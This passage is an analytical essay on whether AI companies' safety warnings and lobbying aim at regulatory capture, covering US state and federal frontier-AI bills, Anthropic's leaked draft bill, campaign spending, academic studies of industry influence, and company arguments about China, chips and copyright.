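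Supporters of regulation reply that a law can exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with Democratic support, set duties that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A law can also apply its strictest duties only to developers with both a large model and large revenue, as California's does. One extra clause in Anthropic's draft could have met most of Sacks's objection to the threshold.

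It would not have satisfied Sacks, who opposes more than the threshold. In September he argued that product liability, not an approval system, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", in the interview reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Like Amodei's, his view of the danger fits the remedy he prefers. He also has a financial interest, because venture capitalists make money when start-ups grow.

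Liability avoids the fixed cost, since a company that harms nobody pays little, whatever its size. But liability works poorly for catastrophes, because a company worth $100 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster and so has too little reason to prevent one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help, though the premium for a small company with a dangerous model might be as hard to afford as the audit.

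Exempting small developers has a drawback too, because their models may also be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that covered only very expensive models, he argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. Legislators therefore have to weigh protecting competition against covering more of the models that could be dangerous.

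### What the companies did in Europe, California and New York

OpenAI's conduct in Europe doesn't fit well with the theory that it wanted heavy rules. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. The company had argued in a paper it gave European officials in September 2022 that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. High-risk status would have required documentation, testing and human oversight. Altman told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

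If OpenAI had wanted to burden smaller rivals, the European high-risk label was a good opportunity, since it would have imposed large fixed costs on every company with a general-purpose model. But OpenAI opposed it. Altman's request to the Senate could still have been sincere, because he wanted licenses for future systems near human ability, while the European rules covered models OpenAI was already selling. His position was still convenient, since the rules he supported would have applied later than the ones he resisted.

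Smaller companies also lobbied in Europe. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned the French start-up Mistral and its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister. He had been known as a critic of the technology industry, but then lobbied for a provision to exempt Mistral from requirements. Another expert described attempts to weaken the act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its computing threshold. A threshold can be a sensible protection for small companies even if a particular company lobbied for it.

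In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from Congress. Google and Meta also opposed it. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI.

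Anthropic's position was in between. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove from the bill a planned new agency and the state's power to punish poor safety practices before any harm had happened. Legislators made many of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The large labs' responses to SB 1047 are better evidence about their sincerity than about the fixed-cost theory. Because the bill exempted almost every small developer, the large labs would have borne the costs and gained no advantage over start-ups. A lab that only wanted to burden rivals would have opposed it, as would one that disliked regulation in general. A lab whose leaders feared catastrophe most had more reason to accept it, unless they thought it badly designed. OpenAI did poorly by that standard, and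 Anthropic did somewhat better.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei defended his caution about legislating in 2023 and 2024. He argued that the dangers were foreseeable then but their exact form wasn't, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He therefore favored starting with transparency rules, which would produce the evidence for stricter ones. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits a company's interests. But a law passed in 2024 would have taken effect around the time that AI might start helping people build biological weapons, according to his own 2023 estimate to the Senate.

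SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, followed the transparency approach. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to report serious safety incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they already followed equivalent federal or European rules.

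Anthropic gave up little by endorsing SB 53, since it had already published a safety policy of this kind in 2023. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might support such a law to turn its existing practices into a legal requirement, which avoids new spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard. SB 53 fits that description well, although the competitors it affects are other billion-dollar companies, not start-ups. A company that sincerely supported transparency would also have backed the bill.

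New York's RAISE Act was similar. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that he worried it was too broad and might endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored it, replied that it didn't apply to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support while asking for a federal law. Amodei now lists RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. Clark's remark doesn't fit well with the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals, though a large company can also benefit from speaking for small ones.

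### Anthropic's testing proposal of June 2026

In the same essay, Amodei said that transparency was no longer enough. He mainly cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed governments and banks. He proposed regulating the most capable models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit any model above a computing threshold to a qualified outside tester, who would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

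The government could then block a model, or reverse its release, if it found the risks unacceptable. A public agency or private organizations could do the testing, but the government would have to authorize and inspect the private organizations, which would have to apply set standards. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Companies would have to guard their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents.

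These were real powers over Anthropic's own products. A government could use them to delay a release worth billions of dollars, and a two-month delay would cost the company much more than the $30 million in the example above. The rules would cover very few developers if the threshold was high, but if it was low, Anthropic could spread testing costs over far more sales than most other developers could, as Sacks says.

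The comparison with aviation supports both sides. Airliners became extremely safe under strict certification, and two companies, Boeing and Airbus, now make most of the large ones. The cost of designing an airliner probably limits the number of manufacturers more than the cost of certifying it, much as the cost of training already limits the number of frontier labs. The 737 MAX is also a warning about who does the testing. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on it, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

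### The bill that leaked in October

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the bill was weaker than the framework in several important respects.

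Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that these conditions resemble the ones in California's laws. But one of those laws, SB 53, uses its definition of catastrophe mainly to decide what companies must disclose, and a risk can be serious enough to disclose long before anyone could prove that it is imminent.

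Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges would give no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators, and they would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

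The rules for evaluators were weaker as well. In June Amodei wanted the government to authorize and inspect private evaluators. The October draft instead had evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. It let labs pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and it gave an evaluator who found an imminent risk 72 hours to report it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

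Sacks attacked the same bill in the same week, but if audits became cheap and easy, as Bullock predicted, they wouldn't ruin many start-ups. The draft could have covered too many companies, as Sacks thought, or required audits that were too gentle, as Bullock thought. But gentler audits would have a smaller fixed cost, so the two complaints can't both be fully right.

The draft also included preemption, meaning that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It would have replaced the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Some of the reaction overstated how unusual this was. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft that would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory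 Standard*. A safety group complained at the time that their plan did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim thought Anthropic's preemption mostly resembled that of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. Anthropic's draft went further by also preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

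Hashim thought the draft had good provisions on company security and ways to handle automated AI research and models that escape containment, but he also thought it showed Anthropic's business interests outweighing its safety concerns. He attributed this to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, which he called capricious, and quoted Mowshowitz's view that the company feared rules against itself more than it feared that government couldn't enforce rules against everyone.

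That is a commercial motive, but a different one from burdening rivals. A lab trying to keep out competitors would want licensed evaluators, demanding standards and a powerful regulator, and Anthropic's draft had none of these. It mostly protected a large developer from the government. The court test has an innocent explanation, because in June Amodei had asked for protection against political decisions, and review by a judge is an obvious way to provide it. Fear of a hostile administration could also explain the lack of licensing, since officials could license only evaluators they expected to fail Anthropic. But that fear doesn't explain why judges had to weigh the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of leaving it on sale, so that provision is the best evidence in the draft for Hashim's reading.

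Anthropic soon backed down. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the company, long seen as the lab that promoted safety, was now on the defensive. By the end of November Amodei was again asking Congress for the power to block releases, and for the power to block training. Public criticism from people who took Anthropic's warnings seriously had changed its position, or at least how it presented it.

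### The bills before Congress in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The table compares them with Anthropic's October draft.

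| Bill | Who tests models | How the government can stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators who certify themselves | It must persuade a federal court | Overrides state laws on frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organizations | The regulator can block it, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
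| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | The developer needs approval before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing in the classic story of regulatory capture. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, and it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. It would therefore combine liability, the remedy Sacks prefers, with the government control he opposes. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.

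The political situation had changed since Anthropic wrote its draft. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The leading bipartisan bill had included preemption in July, but by December none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised one.

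At the end of November, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, was still arguing for one national rulebook. It had already lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A single rulebook saves money for companies of every size because complying with one set of rules takes less legal work than complying with fifty. It could also weaken protection, depending on what the national rules require, and the industry has usually asked for light ones.

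### Lobbying and campaign money

Where public records show the purpose of the spending, companies have spent far more on resisting AI rules than on promoting them. Lobbying reports are a poor guide to purpose because they give a total and a list of subjects, but seldom show which way a company wanted a vote to go. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though its total also covers advertising, privacy and children's safety.

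AI lobbying began to grow as soon as Congress became interested in AI. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023. In Brussels that year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Large companies often have the most control over these associations, so a company can sound open to regulation in its own name while opposing it through an association.

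Campaign money is easier to interpret, because political committees choose sides. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It favors light national rules over state ones, and announced that it would try to defeat Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. The super PAC and its affiliates raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own political committees and had put $65 million into them by early 2026.

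On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, but it put the company in open conflict with the president of its main competitor and one of Silicon Valley's biggest investors, while their allies ran the White House. Hashim and colleagues cite an analysis by Irwin, who expects AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed what both sides spent on the midterms.

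Brockman's donations fit poorly with the theory that OpenAI wants strict rules to shut out competitors. He gave his own money, not the company's, and a president and a chief executive can disagree. But in November 2026 he and Altman jointly called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. The committee that Brockman helped fund is relevant to how much weight to give that appeal.

### What researchers have measured

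Three academic studies examine how AI companies influence regulation, and none of them finds much sign that the companies mainly seek strict rules.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and advocacy groups in the United States, Britain and the EU. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions officials discuss) as an important channel of influence. In 13 they named direct advocacy, and in 10 influence over academics. Experts discussed companies using AI policy against competitors in only three interviews. One of them thought the labs weren't yet seeking barriers to competitors because they had hardly begun to make money from their products. Another was the expert who thought such barriers were irrelevant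 compared with the cost of training.

The first of those reasons no longer holds. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn tens of billions of dollars a year and have market positions to defend, so the same expert might answer differently today. The interviews also record only what informed outsiders believe, and the sample was small. In early 2024, most of these experts didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence.

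*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, draws on 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 from a set the researchers had gathered themselves. The Reuters articles came from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final talks on the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article and marked any of 27 methods of capture, such as lobbying, political donations and disregard for existing law. They found 249 instances.

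They also recorded the arguments that accompanied these methods and found at least one in 49 articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. The researchers sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which covers calls for strict rules because AI could cause a catastrophe. They had a good chance to find such arguments, because one of the three periods included Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, when talk of extinction was near its peak.

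The study's counts are uncertain. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had marked exactly the same methods in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those the researchers had gathered themselves and in 3% of those from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how often capture succeeds. The readers were also looking for arguments that excuse capture, and may not have counted a warning about extinction as one. The study is good evidence that companies often argue against regulation in public, but weaker evidence that they rarely use fear to shape it.

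In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that safety work itself can weaken oversight. Their paper is a legal and conceptual analysis and does not count cases. In their account, companies use privacy techniques, such as training on synthetic data, to place their activities outside existing laws. Companies also present their own model evaluations, alignment methods and open releases as safety measures, which encourages officials to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls.

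This argument links warnings of catastrophe to weak rules. A lab can describe a grave danger, show that it has the best tests for it, and suggest that officials adopt those tests. Anthropic's October draft, which let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards, could have worked this way. But governments also need someone to invent the tests, and the labs know their models best. Yew and Judge show how a company could use safety language against its regulators, but to learn how often this happens, researchers would need to follow particular rules from proposal to enforcement.

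### Meta and the interest in denying danger

Meta's leaders spent years telling the public not to worry about extinction, which suited Meta's business about as well as warnings suited OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute's collection of statements, which runs up to late 2025, includes LeCun calling such fears "complete B.S." and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, comparing the debate to a moral panic. Zuckerberg was milder, describing deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk and preferring to concentrate on present ones. But he thought worries about biological weapons made sense, and he feared an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI.

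Meta was giving away open-weight models at the time. A developer can't recall copies of a model after publishing its weights, whereas it can withdraw a model if it only sells access. Licensing, or a duty to be able to shut a model down, would therefore have threatened Meta's approach more than OpenAI's. Because Meta made its money from advertising, free models cost it little revenue and made it harder for competitors to charge for theirs.

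Commercial interest gives as much reason to doubt LeCun's reassurance as Altman's warnings. A reader who discounts both still needs evidence about the models to judge the danger. In the record of lobbying and campaign money, companies that wanted lighter rules were at least as active as those that wanted stricter ones, which weakens the common assumption that only people who raise alarm have a hidden motive.

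Meta's position on open release changed along with its plans. In July 2025, as Meta spent heavily to build what Zuckerberg called superintelligence, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta had good reason to be more cautious because its models were becoming more capable, but they were also becoming more expensive, which gave it a good commercial reason to stop giving them away.

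But business models don't explain every leader's position. According to the Future of Life Institute, Hassabis regularly discusses extreme risks in interviews, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the Paris summit in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Both men work for Alphabet and depend on the same advertising revenue. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, as Meta did. A ban might help a company that is behind the leaders, but it would also forbid Z.ai from catching up.

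LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company and remained skeptical about the risk of extinction from AI. He no longer had Meta's models to defend, so his skepticism looks like conviction. But his new company is developing an alternative to the language models that the other labs sell, so he still benefits if people believe those models are a dead end.

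## Rivalry with China as an argument for support and lighter rules

Warnings about China give a government reasons to help AI companies, unlike warnings about catastrophe, which give it reasons to slow them down. If the worst outcome is that an authoritarian state builds the most capable AI first, a rule that delays an American lab is dangerous. A company that wants a power line or a loan can also present its request as a matter of national defense.

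The argument depends heavily on the size of the American lead. Suppose six months of compulsory testing would cut the chance of a serious AI accident from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance that China takes the lead from 20% to 25%. The testing would do more harm than good if the two outcomes were equally bad, but would be worth it if an accident were three times as bad. With a lead of two years, the same delay might raise China's chance by only one percentage point, and the testing would be worth it in either case. People who want lighter rules therefore have a reason to describe the lead as small, while people who fear both accidents and China have a reason to try to widen it.

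The labs have used rivalry with China to support four requests: lighter federal rules that override state ones, help with power and data centers, restrictions on Chinese competitors or on chip sales to China, and freedom to train on copyrighted work. These requests help different companies. Almost every American developer would gain from free training data, while chip controls help companies that buy chips and hurt those that sell them.

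### The submissions of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. The plan would set out actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the page where the government published the replies. Anyone who replied therefore had a reason to talk about national rivalry. Even *Comments on AI Action Plan*, from the Washington think tank New America, presented fairness and openness as central to American competitiveness. This makes the companies' patriotic language weak evidence of what they feared, and what they asked for is more informative.

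| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of China | Determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and closing the gap | An adversary that could gain from smuggled chips and stolen models | Named only in a passage on patents |
| Rules | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return for relief from state laws | Government testing of models, compulsory for developers if evidence of critical risks emerges | Preemption of state laws on frontier models |
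| Power and data centers | Tax credits, loans, government purchases, faster permits | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, faster permits | Faster permits, new transmission lines, help with the risks of energy investment |
| Chips and Chinese competitors | Keep chips from China, sell more freely elsewhere, ban Huawei chips abroad | Restrict the H20 chip, tighten limits on other countries, stop smuggling | "Balanced" controls that spare American cloud companies |
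| Copyright | Treat fair use as a matter of national security | No request | Protect fair use and similar exceptions |
| Who would gain most | Developers facing state rules or copyright suits, builders of data centers | Labs that need chips and power | Developers facing state rules or copyright suits, cloud companies with foreign customers |

OpenAI and Google made nearly the same requests about state laws and copyright but gave different reasons. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs tied both requests to competition with the Chinese Communist Party (Lehane, 2025). Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) argued mainly that they would help innovation, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long. The two companies probably wanted these things because both develop AI, and China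 was one of several arguments they could use.

Anthropic (2025) wrote far more about China than Google did, yet it asked for neither preemption nor copyright relief. Copyright relief would clearly have been useful to it, because authors and music publishers were already suing it. Fear of China therefore doesn't automatically lead a lab to ask for lighter rules, although Anthropic did include preemption in the bill it drafted the following year.

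All three companies also wanted the government to buy more AI. Anthropic proposed that agencies identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to each one. OpenAI wanted faster security approval for AI tools, and suggested that a supplier might qualify partly by having its own model in the top 20 on a recognized benchmark. Google asked for action against restrictive software licensing and bundling, which would probably have helped it most against Microsoft.

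### Lighter rules and free training data

Lehane listed four strategic advantages for China: its power to marshal resources, its influence over countries that borrow from it, AI bills in American states, and legal limits in democracies on the use of copyrighted work. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws slow down only the American side.

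He had a point about enforcement, but his example of a harmful law was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. OpenAI's proposal also went well beyond removing duplicate rules. It would protect companies that joined a "purely voluntary" federal program from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. The government would learn more about the models but gain no power to require a test.

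Altman's July 2024 article had already ruled out any third option besides democratic and authoritarian AI. Lehane listed a free market first among the principles of "democratic AI" and wrote that people's freedom to use AI needed protection from both autocrats and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". By that definition, a safety law passed by an elected legislature can count as a threat to democratic AI. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that when politicians describe AI as a winner-take-all race, people who urge caution can look unpatriotic.

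The copyright request relies on the same reasoning. Fair use is an American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges decide each case by weighing factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Lehane argued that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

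This argument leaves out licensing, which a company without fair use could still pay for. OpenAI had already signed licensing deals with several publishers, including News Corp. Licensing all their data would cost American labs money that Chinese labs might not spend, but it would handicap them less than having no data. A license bill of $5 billion, for example, would equal 1% of Stargate's planned cost.

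Fair use saves money for developers of every size, at the expense of writers, artists and publishers, so OpenAI's request for it does not fit the theory that large labs want to burden small ones. OpenAI could afford licenses that would ruin a start-up, and a lab that wanted to keep newcomers out might have welcomed a duty to pay. The White House published the finished Action Plan in July 2025 and left copyright out.

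### Power and data centers

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate two months later, as GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recounts. By March 2025 OpenAI was warning that if the United States didn't move fast, investors' money would flow to projects shaped by the Chinese Communist Party. It asked for exemptions from environmental review on national security grounds. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give data centers priority for gas turbines and transformers. Other buyers of that equipment, such as electricity companies, would have had to wait longer.

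OpenAI also supported "Government offtake and guarantees", meaning federal promises to buy computing power, along with loans and tax credits. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of AI chips. After an outcry, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. Promising to buy computing power moves some of the risk from investors to taxpayers, as does promising to repay a company's debts, though the two commitments are different.

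Anthropic asked for the largest physical buildout. It expected training a single frontier model to take about five gigawatts by 2027, and it wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by then, roughly a tenth of average US electricity use. Google cited a projection that AI data centers worldwide would need almost 40 more gigawatts between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic warned that without enough electricity, American labs might move their work to authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy, where their models would be easier to steal. The labs themselves would decide whether to move, so the warning was partly about their own behavior. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applied its argument about democracy very strictly when it needed capital. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. Two months later *Wired* published a memo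 in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar, despite his misgivings about enriching dictators.

The government gave the companies much of what they wanted on infrastructure. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy association IAPP, found that the Action Plan went further than commenters had suggested on permits for data centers and chip factories. Anthropic noted in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. The administration had favored faster building before it asked for comments, so this overlap doesn't prove that the companies influenced the plan.

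### Chip controls and the dispute with Nvidia

Anthropic made its fullest argument for export controls in its April 2025 *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The framework was a Biden administration rule that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Anthropic wanted to keep it and make it stricter.

Anthropic's reasoning starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably when developers use more computing power, data and parameters. China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity, but it struggles to make advanced chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that American labs had increased their training computation fivefold each year since late 2021, while Chinese labs had increased theirs only threefold. If both had started level, the American labs would have been using about 4.6 times as much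 after three years. Anthropic also quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who had named the embargo on advanced chips as his company's main constraint.

In written answers to a House committee, Anthropic's Jack Clark disputed the common view that DeepSeek's success showed the export controls had failed. DeepSeek had reported training the model underlying R1, its best-known release, on Nvidia's H800 chips, and Clark (2025) thought it had probably bought them before the United States restricted that chip in October 2023. If so, R1 is weak evidence of how well the stricter rules work. But DeepSeek also achieved a lot with limited hardware, and a shortage of chips gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to keep doing that.

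Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, opposed the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had pushed China to develop its own chips and that the United States would do better if the world's developers depended on American ones. Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. When the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, as Anthropic had asked, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell. The government allowed H20 sales again that summer. In January 2026 it let companies apply to sell the more powerful H200 to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

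The January rule requires applicants to certify that their sales won't materially delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users. Chips are scarce, so each one sold to China may be one that an American lab can't buy. Export controls therefore benefit Anthropic both by weakening its Chinese competitors and by increasing the supply of chips available to it.

The other companies' positions also match what they sell. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's support for stronger controls with the stance of Nvidia and Microsoft. Microsoft and Google buy enormous numbers of chips, but they also sell cloud computing around the world, and Google complained that the framework put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. OpenAI wanted to keep China out but move most other countries into the least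 restricted tier. Shortly afterward, it began offering to help foreign governments build data centers. It also described export policy in sales terms, defining the "Total Addressable Market" as the whole world except China and its few allies. Lehane told Fox Business (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*) that the United States should use its exports and its lead "to win the world".

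Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. This was its least noticed request, but it may have had the clearest effect on American rivals. A developer can't publish weights for everyone and keep them from China, so a broad version of this rule would have stopped companies such as Meta from releasing powerful open-weight models. Anthropic would have lost nothing because it doesn't publish its weights.

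Business models thus predict the companies' views on chips better than their views on catastrophe. Amodei's position has carried some commercial risk, though. At Davos in January 2026 he compared chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). Nvidia, which supplied Anthropic with chips, had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Amodei also said that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model. If that was true, weakening Chinese labs would have won Anthropic few customers at the time, though it might have won more later.

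Anthropic also gave up some revenue. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so the loss was probably a few percent of revenue. Outsiders can't check the figure, and the decision strengthened Anthropic's reputation in Washington. Still, OpenAI and Google offered nothing as costly in their submissions, and most of their requests would have saved them money.

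### What the public comments contain

The White House received 10,068 replies to its request. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the full set. They discarded 485 as vague or off topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from respondents they called civil society. The language model assigned each reply up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk".

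The companies mostly stressed American leadership and light regulation, and many wanted federal law to preempt state laws. Civil society groups cared more about trust, accountability and ways to seek redress, and tended to welcome experiments by the states. Anthropic stood out among the companies for emphasizing safety. Companies also disagreed about how to beat China, with Meta arguing that restricting the export of open models would weaken the United States. Another 463 civil society comments contained no detailed proposals but strongly opposed the way companies were developing AI, and many called training on creative work theft.

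The categories are rough. "Civil society" includes private individuals, trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The researchers also told the language model to count appeals to American leadership in international competition as a sign of a national security hawk. Since the government had asked about American dominance, that label may partly reflect how closely respondents followed the question. The quotations also need checking, since Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", when Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm" it.

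*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence commenters gave in 2,664 longer comments on 40 federal requests and proposed rules related to AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a civil society comment of the same length cited about nine. Civil society groups cited government documents and legal sources about twice as often as businesses did, and research articles more than three times as often.

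Some scholars fear that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little support for this in public comments alone, since businesses supplied less evidence than most other organizations. But a company that can meet officials privately has less need to persuade them in a public comment, and a long list of citations can be one-sided. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did.

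In OpenAI's submission, Lehane gave no source for the claim that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, although he could have cited China's 2017 national AI plan, which set that year as its target for world leadership. He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without giving evidence that the state controls the company, rather than just having the legal power to demand data from it. Anthropic's comment on the chip rule, by contrast, has more than 30 footnotes.

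### People with nothing to sell

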